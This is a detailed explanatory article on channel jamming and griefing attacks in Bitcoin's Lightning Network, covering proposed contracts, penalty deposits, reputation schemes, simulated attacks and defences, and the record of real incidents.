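An early reply to Law's post found a serious flaw. A node could ignore a newly offered payment, and its neighbour could not safely cancel without closing the channel. Until the closure was confirmed, the neighbour would owe hold fees to the node behind it, and would be paying the attacker if the attacker also controlled that node. Law's fix requires the receiving node to commit its stake to the burn output before the payment enters the transaction. If it has not done so when the grace period ends, the neighbour cancels and owes nothing. This adds an exchange of messages at each hop, although a later version overlaps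 the steps to avoid the delay.

Honest parties can still lose money. A partner may vanish for months, or both may keep to the rules but disagree about the time after a crash. Law suggests synchronising clocks, keeping logs and allowing a margin for slow messages. A spiteful partner could also burn the money deliberately. To make this costly, each side adds matching funds equal to a fraction *m* of the money at stake, and Law shows that the griefer must lose at least *m*/(1 + *m*) of what the victim loses. In terms of the griefing factor:

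griefing factor ≤ (1 + *m*) ÷ *m*

The factor is at most 3 if *m* is one half and at most 2 if *m* is 1. More matching funds bring it closer to 1 but tie up more money.

A partner might also refuse to sign unless the victim accepts less than a fair share. A victim who cares only about the money would give in, since a reduced share is better than none. Law proposes leaving these decisions to software that never negotiates. The scheme therefore depends on each side believing that the other would rather burn money than be cheated.

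### A contract that rewards answering

Antoine Riard has tried to build the missing clock out of Bitcoin scripts. In *Garbled Circuit and Channel Jamming* (Riard, 2026), he began in January by having two neighbouring nodes exchange numbered messages at regular intervals and use the count as a shared clock. The simplest version failed because the upstream node could always deny having received the secret.

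Riard then suggested disguising the messages so that the upstream node would acknowledge each one without knowing whether it contained the secret. The nodes on either side of a router could still conspire to make the router look late. In May, Riard explained that a remedy sketched in January for this problem did not work either, because the downstream node could skip the message exchange by closing its channel and publishing the secret on the blockchain.

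Riard's newer design, *Conditional Message Transfer Contract To Solve Jamming*, appeared in August 2026. In it, Alice offers Bob a payment, and Bob locks up the largest fee he could owe for withholding it. They divide the time until the deadline into points and prepare a transaction for each point that splits the fee according to how late the point is. They encrypt these transactions so that each becomes usable only when certain secrets are revealed.

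At every point, Bob reveals his secret for that moment and asks Alice to reveal hers. Each completed exchange leaves evidence that both were online. The contract can then end in three ways:

- **Message transfer success.** Bob delivers the payment secret and Alice acknowledges it. They split the fee according to the time of delivery.
- **Liveliness challenge.** Alice was offline or refused to acknowledge. After the deadline, Bob publishes a challenge, and if Alice does not answer it in time, Bob recovers the fee minus a penalty.
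- **Message transfer failure.** Bob was offline or never delivered the secret. After the deadline and a further safety delay, Alice publishes a challenge, and if Bob does not answer it in time, Alice takes the whole fee.

Alice has a reason to keep answering Bob, because each answer earns her another part of the fee. She also does not know when Bob will obtain the payment secret, and if she stops answering, he can leave on the terms that suit him best. Bob must keep asking or he loses the penalty.

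No one has proven that these incentives balance. Riard writes that both the cryptography and the economics need further analysis, and has not settled how large the penalties should be. The published version covers a single pair of neighbours and runs on the blockchain. Riard leaves fitting it inside a channel for later. On a real route, Bob would also have to show Alice that a delay was Carol's fault. Riard suggests Bob could present either the payment secret or evidence that the channel with Carol had closed.

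One reader asked whether a block-based clock is limited to slow disputes. Riard thinks it isn't, because the blockchain's authority matters more than its speed. The cost of using the blockchain is another difficulty. A hold fee like the 48 satoshis in the earlier example is far below the 925 satoshis that a median force close costs, so the threat of a challenge is convincing only when the payment is large or the delay is long.

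### Penalties for missing the deadline

Enforcing a penalty through a deposit requires knowing only whether the deadline has passed, not the exact timing. HTLC-GP, the contract in *Griefing-Penalty*, requires every node that accepts a conditional payment to lock a deposit, which it forfeits if the payment expires. The penalty is proportional to the amount of the payment and the length of the lock. In the paper's example, Alice offers Bob one millisatoshi for three days at a penalty rate of 0.001 per minute. Over three days, or 4,320 minutes, the penalty comes to 4.32 millisatoshis, which Bob must deposit.

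On a longer route, each node's deposit covers everyone before that node on the route. If a payment runs from Alice through Dave and Charlie to Bob, Bob's deposit covers the other three. When Bob stalls, Charlie collects the deposit, keeps a share and pays Dave, who also keeps a share and pays Alice. The honest nodes gain money, and Bob bears the whole cost. In simulations, an attacker needed 4 times the budget required with ordinary HTLCs on four-hop routes, and 12 times on 20-hop routes. Blocking a competitor's channels to capture its fees was profitable without the deposits but lost money with them.

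Honest users would have to make large deposits. At the example's rate, a recipient with three parties to compensate would have to lock about 13 times the payment if all three contracts ran for three days. Someone with no money in a channel could not receive anything. Smaller payments also require smaller deposits, so the deposit adds little to the cost of filling slots with tiny payments. And since the payer collects the penalty, the payer may prefer to obstruct a cancellation, which is known as reverse-griefing. The simplest version of the contract relies on people preferring to have their money free.

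*Strategic Analysis of Griefing Attack in Lightning Network*, which shares several authors with *Griefing-Penalty*, found a more basic weakness. An attacker who cares about money will not let the deadline pass. Bob can hold the payment until just before it expires, then settle privately with Charlie and keep the deposit, having locked everyone's money for almost the full period. The contract therefore punishes only those who forget the deadline or do not mind losing money. Mazumdar et al. conjecture that no efficient protocol can penalise such an attacker with Bitcoin's current scripting system. The obstacle is again that a script can check whether a deadline has passed but not how long a payment was held.

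Their modified contract, HTLC-GP-zeta, makes the attack less efficient without removing this loophole. It guarantees each victim a minimum compensation, ζ (zeta), set as a share of the payment, and limits the length of routes so that the deposits can cover it. With ζ at 2.5 per cent and at most ten hops, the coins an attacker could lock fell to 28 per cent in simulations, whereas under HTLC-GP they never fell below 40 per cent. Shorter routes help even if nobody pays a penalty. Cutting the longest route from 20 channels to 10 lowers the griefing factor of a single unfinished payment from 19 to 9, but leaves honest senders with fewer routes.

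### Locks that do not grow with the route

*Sprites and State Channels* (Miller, Bentov and colleagues, 2017) aimed to shorten the lock itself. On Lightning, the lock time grows with the length of the route, because every routing node adds its own safety margin.

Sprites gives all the channels on a route the same deadline. A single contract on the blockchain, the preimage manager, records whether anyone published the secret in time. In a dispute, every channel's contract checks that record, so either all of them pay or none do. A router can no longer pay C without being able to collect from A, so it needs no extra time margin.

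If Δ is the time needed to get a transaction onto the blockchain, the worst-case lock on a route of ℓ channels is roughly ℓ × Δ on Lightning. With Sprites, it is roughly Δ plus the time for ℓ ordinary messages, which is usually seconds. With ten channels and a Δ of 80 blocks, Sprites shortens the worst-case lock from 800 blocks (five and a half days) to about 80 (13 hours). The reduction is smaller when measured as money multiplied by time, because later channels on Lightning have shorter deadlines. One coin sent over those ten channels can tie up 4,400 coin-blocks on Lightning and 800 with Sprites, a ratio of 5.5. With 20 channels, the ratio is 10.5.

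Miller and colleagues also simulated whole networks and found that Sprites carried more payments with less locked money, especially in networks without large hubs. But the design needs a transaction that can depend on an event recorded elsewhere on the blockchain. Ethereum's contracts allow this, and Miller and colleagues conjecture that Bitcoin's do not.

A shorter lock does not in itself make an attack more expensive. The griefing factor of an unfinished payment stays the same, because the attacker's money is also freed sooner, and a jammer who pays no fees can start again. Nodes would also have to refuse distant deadlines, since a sender could still ask for two weeks. Lightning nodes cannot refuse them without blocking honest payments on long routes, but with Sprites a low limit would have little effect on honest users.

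Shorter locks are more useful when combined with an unconditional fee. If a payment could last only 80 blocks, a slow jammer would have to refill a channel's 483 slots about 25 times in two weeks. With a fee of 10 millisatoshis per payment, the attack would cost about 120 satoshis instead of about 5, still a tenth of what the node in the 2024 test would normally earn. An unconditional fee of about 10 per cent, just within BOLT 1052's cap, would cover the rest.

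## Reputation between nodes and the attempts to break it

An upfront fee small enough for honest payers cannot cover a payment that hangs for two weeks. On Bitcoin Optech's podcast in late 2025, Kirk-Cohen said that a hundredth of a cent might be a reasonable charge for a payment that takes a second, but at the same rate per second, a payment that could last two weeks would have to cost about $120 upfront. Kirk-Cohen and Shikhelman therefore rely on local reputation against slow jamming. Each node scores its direct neighbours based on the fees it has earned through them and how quickly the payments finished.

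Nodes do not share these scores. Onion routing already prevents a node from seeing past its neighbours, and Kirk-Cohen argues that sharing information would expose Lightning to centralisation and censorship.

### How a node scores a neighbour

Shikhelman (2023) described an early form of the score on the developers' mailing list that February. A neighbour had a good reputation if its payments had brought in enough fees over a set period, and a fee counted for less the longer the payment took. Ten seconds was normal, so only a sixth of the fee counted if a payment took a minute.

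By 2024 the score also took account of how much harm a neighbour could do. Suppose A asks B to forward a payment to C. B decides whether to trust A in three steps:

1. B adds up the fees that A's payments have earned it over the past six months.
2. B subtracts a charge for every payment that A has in flight on the strength of its reputation, including the new one.
3. B compares the remainder with the revenue that its channel with C has brought in over the past two weeks. If the remainder is at least as large, A's reputation is good enough for this payment.

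A payment can normally stay open for at most two weeks, so A passes only if it has already paid B as much as B would lose if A blocked the channel with C for that long. A has six months to pay B what B could lose in two weeks, so an ordinary neighbour has a chance to qualify.

The charge in the second step treats each payment as if it will hang until its deadline:

charge = fee × seconds until the deadline ÷ 90

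A payment should normally take at most 90 seconds, which leaves room for recipients who wait up to a minute for all the parts of a split payment. The charge is what B would have earned if the same slot had carried a new payment every 90 seconds.

For example, suppose A's payments have earned B 30,000 satoshis in six months and the channel with C has earned 12,000 in two weeks. Each payment carries a fee of 10 satoshis and has a deadline 80 blocks, or 48,000 seconds, away. B deducts about 5,300 satoshis from A's record for each open payment, so A can have three open at once before a fourth would bring the remainder below 12,000. If a payment settles within a second, B cancels the deduction and adds the fee to A's record. If it hangs for all 80 blocks, B makes almost the whole deduction permanent.

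B also divided each channel into two parts, which by default each had half the slots and half the funds. Anyone could use the general part, but B reserved the protected part for neighbours with good reputations. To use the protected part, a payment also needed an endorsement, a flag with which A vouched that the payment would finish quickly. B then endorsed the payment to C. If A had not endorsed the payment or lacked the reputation, B confined it to the general part, and rejected it if that part was full. An unendorsed payment could improve A's record by succeeding quickly but could never harm it, which gave new nodes a way to build a reputation.

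Honest traffic rarely fills a channel, so the protected part should matter only during an attack. Jamming is still possible under this design. As with unconditional fees, Kirk-Cohen and Shikhelman promise in *Hybrid Jamming Mitigation* only that an attack will not reduce the target's income. They count only forwarding fees, the only income a node can observe within the protocol. A company that would also lose customers would have to add that loss to its own calculation.

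### The attackathon of 2024

In 2024 Kirk-Cohen and Shikhelman invited a group of Lightning developers to an "attackathon" to try to break the design. They then developed the attacks and ran them on the 50-node test network that they also used to estimate the cost of fast jamming. The network's LND nodes were set up to copy the surroundings of one large routing node, and the simulator that generated honest traffic also gave every node a payment history. To keep the tests short, they cut the six-month window to 24 hours and the two-week window to one hour.

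Two teams at the event had tried the direct approach, in which the attacker earns a good reputation with successful payments and then uses it to fill the protected part. In the slow-jamming test, the attacker held more than 440 of one channel's slots for about ten minutes in each of ten runs. It paid the target an average of 1,340,548 millisatoshis, 11 per cent more than the 1,205,876 the target would normally earn in two weeks. The target's total income was about 20 per cent above normal. About 7 per cent of that income came from honest payers, mostly in a single run, and the rest came from the attacker.

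The design therefore met its goal, but almost anyone could afford the attack. At an assumed $100,000 per bitcoin, or a tenth of a cent per satoshi, the attacker spent about $1.34.

Kirk-Cohen and Shikhelman compared a ten-minute attack with two weeks of income because the attacker could have held the same payments for two weeks. Their estimate of normal income looks uncertain. Normal income in the same simulator was 15,030 millisatoshis for ten minutes, which would come to about 30 million over two weeks. That is 25 times the figure they used, and they do not explain the difference. If the ten-minute rate were typical, the attacker would have covered less than a twentieth of the target's loss. The shortened windows, on the other hand, made the attack easier than it would be in real use, where an attacker would have to match two weeks of the channel's revenue instead of one hour.

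Other teams looked for ways to gain reputation cheaply. In a laddering attack, the attacker builds reputation with a small node and uses that node's reputation with a busier one. Kirk-Cohen and Shikhelman tested about 23 billion randomly generated cases and found none in which this both saved money and did damage, largely because of the charge for payments in flight. In their worked example, the small node has 20,000 units of reputation to spare with the busier one. If the deadline is 160 blocks away, that covers only one payment with a fee of fewer than 20 units, which is far too little to fill a channel. When they dropped the condition that the target must have enough reputation with its neighbour to get a $1 payment endorsed, some attackers saved about 5 per cent.

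In a surge attack, the attacker sends so many successful payments through a channel that its revenue rises, which raises the reputation threshold until honest neighbours no longer qualify for the protected part of the channel. A similar search of about 22 billion cases found no attack that left the target worse off, but a commenter then improved the search program and found many. In one case, a target with 18 neighbours would normally have earned 0.58 bitcoin in two weeks. The attacker paid it 0.29 bitcoin to push up the threshold, and the target lost all its income from honest payments.

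The surge attack broke the scheme's promise of compensation, leaving the target with half its usual revenue. But this weakness is expensive to exploit. The target's net loss was about 0.3 bitcoin, roughly what the attacker spent, so the griefing factor was about 1, compared with 19 for an unfinished payment across 20 channels on today's network.

### The sink attack

Matt Morehouse, a Lightning security researcher, found a much cheaper attack. The 2024 design scored A, the neighbour that sends a payment to B, but A has almost no control over how long the payment takes, because only C or someone beyond C can hold it.

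In a sink attack, a node next to the target offers cheap routes to attract honest payments, then holds the endorsed ones. The target's other neighbours vouched for these payments, so they lose their reputations although they did nothing wrong. The attacker then fills the general part of the target's channels with its own payments. The protected part is still empty, but the target no longer lets anyone use it.

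On the 50-node network, this cut the target's revenue to 15 per cent of normal. The attacker paid to open 11 channels, plus small unconditional fees on the payments that filled the general part. The median on-chain cost of channels that closed in 2026 was 785 satoshis each, so opening and closing 11 would cost less than $9. The design had given an attacker a new way to shut out honest neighbours, by ruining their scores instead of filling every slot.

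Kirk-Cohen and Shikhelman considered leaving the problem to senders, whose software could learn to avoid a slow node after one delay. They rejected this because an attacker could still do the damage if it attracted payments from enough senders. Senders could also avoid new channels, but that would favour established operators, and an attacker could open its channels well in advance.

### From endorsement to accountability

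Under their first remedy, B would check A's reputation as before and then apply the same test to C before forwarding an endorsed payment. B would compare the fees it had earned by forwarding payments to C over six months, less the charge for payments C was still holding, with two weeks of revenue from the channel with A. If C failed the test, B would have to reject the payment. Removing the endorsement would not protect B, because B would already have committed a slot in its channel with A.

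To avoid too many rejections, senders would endorse a payment only after an ordinary attempt had failed. With this rule, nodes dropped fewer than 0.5 per cent of payments in tests on the 50-node network. In the sink attack, the attacker's score fell as soon as it began holding payments, and the target stopped sending it endorsed ones. The target lost no revenue, because its income from the attacker's cheap routes made up for the damage. Kirk-Cohen and Shikhelman cautioned that they had run this test only twice.

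Morehouse and a developer who posts as ProofOfKeags questioned why the design scored A at all. B knows more than A does about how C behaves, so A's endorsement does little to predict C's behavior. Morehouse suggested scoring only C. Unconditional fees already cover fast jamming, which comes from senders, while slow jamming needs someone further along the route to withhold an answer. Under this rule, a new node could immediately pay through protected resources if every node ahead of it had a good reputation, but it could not receive payments that way until it had earned a good reputation itself.

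In 2025 Kirk-Cohen and Shikhelman tested this idea and first argued that B should score both A and C. If B scores only C, an attacker can build a reputation with the target's neighbours and then jam the target's channels with those neighbours, without paying the target. If B scores only A, the attacker can exploit the same weakness at the other end of the channel. Scoring both would force the attacker to pay at both ends.

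A commenter replied that neither version pays the nodes in the middle of a long route. The attacker needs a good reputation only with the first and last honest nodes, and the payment then damages every node in between. By this estimate, an attacker using the longest possible route could do about 24 times as much damage for the same price.

Shikhelman, answering on Kirk-Cohen's behalf, argued that the nodes in the middle had already compensated each other. T accepts endorsed payments from its honest neighbour A only because A has paid T enough over the past six months to cover what T could lose. Shikhelman also doubted that an attacker could multiply the damage so easily. A neighbour that can send many endorsed payments has a valuable channel, so earning a reputation with that neighbour would be expensive.

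In April 2025, *Project Updates*, the project's progress log, noted that once honest nodes had lost their reputations with one another in an attack, an attacker could keep the general part of their channels full at no cost. The honest nodes could not then rebuild their reputations, because their payments would never get through. By May the team was looking for ways to make the general part more expensive to fill.

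The resulting design scores only the outgoing neighbour, as Morehouse had suggested, and replaces the endorsement with an accountable signal. With an endorsement, A vouched for a payment whose speed it could not control. With the accountable signal, B warns C that C's reputation depends on how quickly the payment finishes, and C can choose whom to pass it to.

As Kirk-Cohen explained on the podcast, a sender normally leaves the signal off, and each node forwards the payment without it as long as the general part has room. If it is full, B checks C's reputation and, if it is good enough, lets the payment use the protected part and switches the signal on. Every later node must then either forward the payment to a neighbour with a good reputation or reject it. A node can lose reputation only over payments that carry the signal, so in quiet times reputations can only grow.

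Another guest on the podcast asked whether an attacker could still ruin the relationship between two honest nodes. Suppose Alice sends Bob a payment with the signal on, and the next node after Bob is Mallory, an attacker. Kirk-Cohen answered that Bob forwards the payment only if Mallory has earned him more than he would lose if Alice stopped trusting him, so Mallory could still do harm but would have to pay for it first.

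Two changes make the general part harder to fill. First, each neighbour can use only a limited share of it. Kirk-Cohen's team took this idea from Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, which limits how much of its list of other nodes can come from any one source. Second, the team set aside a small third part for times of congestion. Neighbours without a good reputation can use it, but under strict limits.

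### The October 2025 simulations

By October 2025 the team had rerun its attacks against the new design. *Outgoing Reputation* (Kirk-Cohen, 2025) reports the results without units. The software's guide, Kirk-Cohen's *Jamming Simulator*, gives revenue in millisatoshis, and a larger unit would not make sense. If the figures were in whole satoshis, the target of the sink attack would normally earn 84 bitcoin in fees, more than 2 per cent of all the money in Lightning's public channels. The table converts the results to satoshis and, at the same assumed price of $100,000 per bitcoin, to dollars.

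| Attack | Target's normal revenue (sat) | Target's revenue under attack (sat) | Attacker's prepayment (sat) | Prepayment in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow slot jamming | 835 | 247,946 | 247,269 | about $247 |
| Slow liquidity jamming | 835 | 3,240,063 | 3,240,386 | about $3,240 |
| Sink attack | 8,405,843 | 15,453,672 | none | none |

The prepayment is the fees the attacker pays to earn its reputation before it starts jamming. It was nearly 300 times the target's normal revenue for slow slot jamming and nearly 3,900 times for liquidity jamming. In 2024 the attacker had paid only 11 per cent more than the target's normal revenue.

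The charge for payments in flight is probably the main reason for such high ratios, because it does not depend on how much the channel usually earns. Suppose an attacker holds 240 protected slots with payments that each have a one-satoshi fee and a deadline 80 blocks away. The charge alone would be about 128,000 satoshis, even if the channel earned almost nothing. In 2024 Kirk-Cohen and Shikhelman called this charge steep and said they might lower it if it proved too high for honest nodes. A lower charge would bring what the attacker pays closer to what the target loses.

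The targets in the first two tests normally earned less than a dollar, so the ratios are weak evidence about busy nodes. If a single channel earned 8.4 million satoshis, as the target of the sink attack did, an attacker would first have to match that revenue. A charge of 250,000 satoshis would then add only 3 per cent. The owner would still receive compensation, but with a much smaller margin.

In the sink attack, the attacker made no prepayment and earned its reputation by forwarding honest payments. Once it started holding payments, its score fell and the target soon stopped trusting it. The target's revenue was 84 per cent above normal, because the new routes brought in more traffic than the attacker could destroy. In 2024, the same attack had cut a node's revenue to 15 per cent of normal.

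These figures leave out the cost of filling the general part of the channels, which the simulator filled for free. Kirk-Cohen estimates that a real attacker would have to open about 50 channels, or find 40 separate routes through the network, for each channel it wanted to fill. The sink attack filled the general part of 16 channels, so it would need about 800 new channels, costing about $630 at the 2026 median of 785 satoshis each. Finding routes through existing channels could be cheaper, so this is not a firm minimum.

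The team also tested whether the limits on the general part would hinder honest users. It simulated payments averaging $10 and then $100 on a copy of the real network, with and without the new rules, and found no significant change in how often payments failed. Kirk-Cohen concluded that the design was "good enough" and invited others to attack the simulator.

### Who may go without compensation or reputation

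Kirk-Cohen accepts that an attacker who builds a reputation and then jams a chain of nodes compensates only the last of them. She calls this unavoidable when nodes use only local information. The earlier argument that honest neighbours have already paid one another still applies, but that money came from ordinary business, not from the attacker. A node in the middle of the chain keeps its past income but loses new income during the attack.

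At the simulated price of 247,269 satoshis per channel, jamming the 14,000 channels in Riard and Naumenko's attack on the whole network would cost about 35 bitcoin, which the attacker would not get back. If each prepayment covered 24 channels, the commenter's worst case, the cost would fall to about 1.4 bitcoin. Riard and Naumenko estimate that without the defence, the attacker would lose no more than 0.028 bitcoin a month in interest on their capital. Even in the worst case, a two-week attack would cost about a hundred times as much with the defence as without it. This calculation is rough because real prices would vary from channel to channel and the simulations did not test an attack on this scale.

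A node with many small neighbours may also find that none of them can earn a good reputation. The fees a neighbour generates over six months, or about 24 weeks, must match two weeks of revenue on the other channel. If it contributes a steady share of that revenue, its record is 12 times its two-week contribution. With 12 equal neighbours, each one just reaches the threshold before any deduction for payments in flight. With 13 or more, none of them can qualify. The commenter who found the surge attacks pointed this out for the 2024 design, and the same arithmetic applies to outgoing scores when many customers receive payments through one large channel.

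This is the normal position of a wallet provider, which may serve thousands of customers through a few large channels. The commenter suggested that providers use their own scoring rules, since they know their customers' traffic and could score it better than a general formula. Until providers work out how those rules should operate, many mobile users would, during an attack, have to rely on the general part and the small part set aside for congestion.

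More nodes can build a good reputation in smaller networks of equals. In a simulation of 100 nodes sampled from the real network, 60 to 70 per cent could do so, according to *Project Updates*. The rest would compete for whatever general resources the attacker left free.

New nodes start with no record. In a 2023 mailing-list reply, Kirk-Cohen and Shikhelman argued that this hardly matters in normal times, when small nodes need little from their neighbours. During an attack, they said, small nodes would compete for the scarce resources of large routing nodes, but could still trade with nodes of their own size, with whom a good reputation is easier to earn. Under the 2025 design, a newcomer can also send payments through protected resources as long as the nodes ahead of it have good reputations. A new merchant is worse off because it needs to receive payments, and its neighbour must reject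 any that arrive with the signal on.

Even an established node might lose reputation unfairly because of the 90-second limit. An attacker could answer just within the limit while ordinary network delays pushed the honest node next to it past 90 seconds. In the discussion of the 2025 results, Shikhelman estimated the effect of this attack, assuming that the honest node handles about 85 honest payments a day and generously allowing the attacker 500 payments at once through a single channel. The attacker could then reduce the node's reputation by less than 2 per cent and would pay more than three times that amount in fees. This estimate depends on unconditional fees, so the reputation system would be weaker without them.

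All the revenue figures come from simulated traffic. The payment simulator spreads payments over the network based on assumptions about who pays whom, and *Jamming Simulator* calls the result a best guess. The 2025 simulator also models channels without running real Lightning software, so it is fast enough to simulate the whole public network on a laptop. Kirk-Cohen says real data is still needed to check whether neighbours can gain reputation, whether limits on the general part make payments less reliable, and how large each part should be.

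In an early sample of real data, none of the roughly ten large nodes that the team examined ever had more than ten payments in flight at once, so general resources would probably be enough in normal times. The sample doesn't show whether small neighbours could earn a good reputation, because it included only large nodes.

### Credentials for senders

In November 2022, Riard proposed a reputation system that would follow the sender instead of the neighbour. A routing node would forward a payment only if the sender attached tokens that the same node had issued earlier (Bitcoin Optech, 2022). The node would sign the tokens blindly, so it could later recognise its own signature without knowing which sender had received the token.

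Each node could decide how to hand out its tokens. A sender might buy the first ones with a small upfront payment and receive more whenever a payment succeeded. A node could also give tokens to anyone who proved they owned bitcoin. Riard expected the cost to fall to nothing in quiet times, since successful payments would replace the tokens they used. During an attack, nodes could demand more tokens for the same slot. A node that refused its own tokens would risk losing business, because senders could route around it.

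Shikhelman asked whether users could sell their tokens to each other. Riard thought a market was unlikely, because a seller can't prove they haven't kept a copy to spend first. Shikhelman also asked about payments whose recipient hides the last part of the route, so the sender doesn't know which nodes' tokens to attach. The recipient could apparently supply those tokens in encrypted form.

With tokens, the sender would pay directly, and honest neighbours would not lose reputation over a stranger's payment. But a slow jammer could still buy tokens, so the defence would depend on each node setting the right price. Every sender would also have to collect tokens from the nodes on its routes, whereas local reputation only requires senders to set a flag.

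Michael Folkson, who took part in the mailing-list discussion, objected to building any reputation system into the protocol. He expected reputation to matter on Lightning but wanted competing companies and projects to manage it, each with its own measures, because protocol developers would otherwise end up deciding who earns routing fees. He warned that a protocol-level system would fall apart if an attacker found even one case in which an innocent party took the blame.

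Less than two years later, the sink attack did this to the neighbour-based design. Outgoing scores fixed that weakness in the simulations, partly because they avoid the judgement that worried Folkson. B counts a payment's delay against C without needing to find out who caused it, and relies on having already earned enough from C to cover the loss.

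## What has happened on live networks

Most of the costs and defences described so far come from simulations and test networks. The evidence from the real Lightning Network is more limited and consists of a jamming attack that the victims had agreed to, a record of other kinds of attack, and a few defences that developers have built into working software.

### The test of November 2020

In November 2020, Joost Jager jammed channels that held real money. He had suggested earlier that year that nodes pay to receive conditional payments. The channels belonged to three volunteers with connected routing nodes: Clark Burkhardt, Phillip Sheppard and an operator who writes as Jestopher. Jestopher described the experience in Bitcoin Magazine's *Good Griefing*. Filling a channel's slots also stops its owners from closing it by agreement, because a cooperative close can't happen while payments are pending.

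Jestopher's node soon became unreliable, and several apps crashed. The only clue to the cause came from Thunderhub, a dashboard for node operators that shows the number of pending payments and warns that a channel can hold at most 483. Then a Telegram bot that monitored the node reported that the jammed channel was force-closing, which nobody had planned.

Two bugs in LND had caused the jammed channel to close. When a channel had no free slot, LND retried the next payment endlessly instead of reporting that it had failed, which brought the node down. When the node reconnected, its partner rejected the signature on the new balance, and the channel force-closed. Jestopher notes that the signature bug could appear on any reconnection but was more likely with many pending payments. The cost simulations did not include this kind of damage.

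Jestopher estimated that force-closing one jammed channel could easily cost a million satoshis, then worth $368. Each payment pending when a channel closes may need its own follow-up transaction, so a full channel could need 483 of them. Jestopher assumed a fee rate of 50 satoshis per virtual byte. The estimate may be too low, because at that rate it allows only about 41 virtual bytes per transaction, and a refund takes about 166. With 166 virtual bytes per transaction, the total cost would be about four million satoshis. According to Kumar, the median force close in 2020 cost 14,318 satoshis.

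Payments below the dust limit, the smallest amount worth claiming on the blockchain, need no follow-up transaction. The commitment transaction in Jestopher's published log has only two outputs, so the test payments were probably too small to need one. The cheapest slot jamming also uses tiny payments, so it would not impose the cost of follow-up transactions. To impose that cost, an attacker would have to lock up more money.

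The cost also depends on transaction fee rates. In 2026, transactions that collected small leftover outputs from closed channels paid a median of 1.66 satoshis per virtual byte. At that rate, even the higher estimate would be only about 133,000 satoshis.

Jestopher saw no good way out for a victim, who could only wait or force-close the channel, which would hand the attacker a victory.

### No malicious campaign on record

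As of late 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a malicious jamming campaign on Lightning. Jestopher called it "a miracle" that nobody had used the attack maliciously. In *Let's discuss this specific attack on Bitcoin*, a TFTC newsletter responding to Naumenko's guide to jamming, the writer also knew of no case. Shinobi wrote in *Is Channel Jamming A Threat To Bitcoin's Lightning Network?* that the problem had not really harmed the network so far. In October 2025, Kirk-Cohen told Bitcoin Optech's podcast that jamming was a long-known and still open vulnerability, but mentioned no victims. Some introductory guides say that jamming has occurred in the wild, which is true of at least the 2020 test.

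Kumar's timeline of 2026 lists attacks on Lightning that used methods other than griefing and jamming. In July, a wave of denial-of-service attacks hit Tor, an anonymity network that many operators use to connect their nodes. In August, BTCPay Server, which makes software for merchants who accept bitcoin, reported that attackers could obtain the credentials for merchants' LND nodes and had stolen funds. Merchants found their channels force-closed and their balances gone. In October, the maintainers of Core Lightning warned that attackers were targeting nodes without the latest fixes.

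Another theft followed in November. According to Whale Alert's *LNbits urges operators to take Lightning Network servers offline after security compromises* (2026), the Lightning software project LNbits told operators to shut down their servers after several break-ins. One operator reported unauthorised withdrawals of 2,285,545 satoshis.

The Tor wave was the closest of these to griefing, since it cut people off without taking their money. Overnight, the share of channel directions towards Tor-only nodes that neighbours had marked as disabled rose from 23.7 to 43.5 per cent, and it took about two weeks to come back down. Kumar also estimated that the wave reduced the share of node pairs able to send each other 100,000 satoshis by about 16 percentage points, twice as much as the Core Lightning shutdown in August. But the attack was on Tor, and the harm to Lightning may have been incidental.

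### Why nobody may have bothered

Jestopher's explanation is that people using Lightning want it to succeed as an open payment network. If so, this protection could weaken as the network attracts people who don't care whether it succeeds.

The rewards also look small. Jestopher considers two motives, ransom and competition. To demand a ransom, an attacker has to contact the victim, which is risky, and the victim cannot be sure that paying will end the attack.

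Jestopher uses figures for Loop, a Lightning Labs service that was buying liquidity from routing nodes, to estimate what a node could gain by jamming its competitors. Loop sometimes paid a fee of 0.25 per cent and used up 16 million satoshis of a node's liquidity in about two weeks, so the node earned about 20,000 satoshis a week. If the node jammed its competitors, Loop might pay 0.3 per cent and use up the same amount in one week, and the node would earn 48,000 satoshis. The extra 28,000 satoshis were worth about $10 at the exchange rate Jestopher used. The theft that followed the LNbits break-ins took about 80 times as much from a single operator.

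These explanations are plausible but untested, and neither would stop an attacker who wants to cause damage for its own sake.

### What a lack of reports can show

The lack of reports is fairly good evidence that nobody has jammed the whole network for long. In Riard and Naumenko's model, blocking a fifth of all channels makes the network almost unusable, and a failure on that scale would be hard to miss.

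Small or brief attacks are much harder to detect. A stalled payment that someone cancels before its deadline leaves no trace on the blockchain, and onion routing hides who sent it. Jestopher knew that an attack was coming and still found only one tool that hinted at it. An operator without that warning could easily have blamed the crashes on faulty software. Public network announcements would not help much either. They show when neighbours can no longer reach a node, which is how Kumar measured the Tor wave, but a jammed node may still answer its neighbours.

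The blockchain records payments that were still stuck when a channel closed, and Kumar traced some of them through several closures. These multi-closure payments were involved in a quarter of the force closes in which someone had to settle a pending payment on the blockchain. A jam could cause this pattern, but so could an offline node or a software fault.

Sudden waves of closures are just as hard to interpret. On 1 September 2024, 8,990 channels outside the public network, holding 36.7 bitcoin, force-closed within about two hours, and the blockchain does not show why. In the summer of 2026, Kumar traced each of the two busiest days for force closes to a single large operator. Without that check, either day could have looked like an attack.

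### When a jam can cost the victim money

In June 2025, Riard disclosed CVE-2025-27586, a weakness through which griefing could lead to on-chain costs or even theft. In many channels, the owner has to add money from a separate reserve to get the closing transaction confirmed quickly. Pending payments make that transaction larger, so speeding it up costs more. If an attacker fills the channel with pending payments while fees are high, the reserve may run out. The owner could then miss a deadline and pay out one payment without collecting the matching one. Riard considered the attack feasible but had not tested it in real conditions. The Lightning implementations have added partial safeguards, including keeping larger reserves and refusing new channels or payments when the reserve is low.

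Refunds arrive late more often when fees are high. In 2023, a year of high fees, 18.2 per cent of refund transactions confirmed more than 40 blocks after the deadline, compared with 6.5 to 8 per cent in each of the four years before. Some routing nodes allow a margin of only 40 blocks.

Even so, Kumar found only 38 payments since 2021, worth 0.44 bitcoin in total, in which a routing node paid out and did not collect. The losses did not cluster in 2023. In each case, the secret the node needed was already on the blockchain, typically 58 blocks before the node lost its chance to collect. The nodes were probably offline or failed to act, and there is no sign that high fees priced them out.

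Kumar did find traces of one deliberate attack of a different kind. In 2026, an operator tested replacement cycling, the refund-blocking attack, against one of its own nodes. The attack was visible in the order of the transactions, but jamming can occur without leaving any transactions.

### Defences in working software

Circuit Breaker is an add-on that Jager wrote to protect nodes from a flood of pending payments. Bitcoin Optech describes it as a partial remedy that requires no change to the Lightning protocol.

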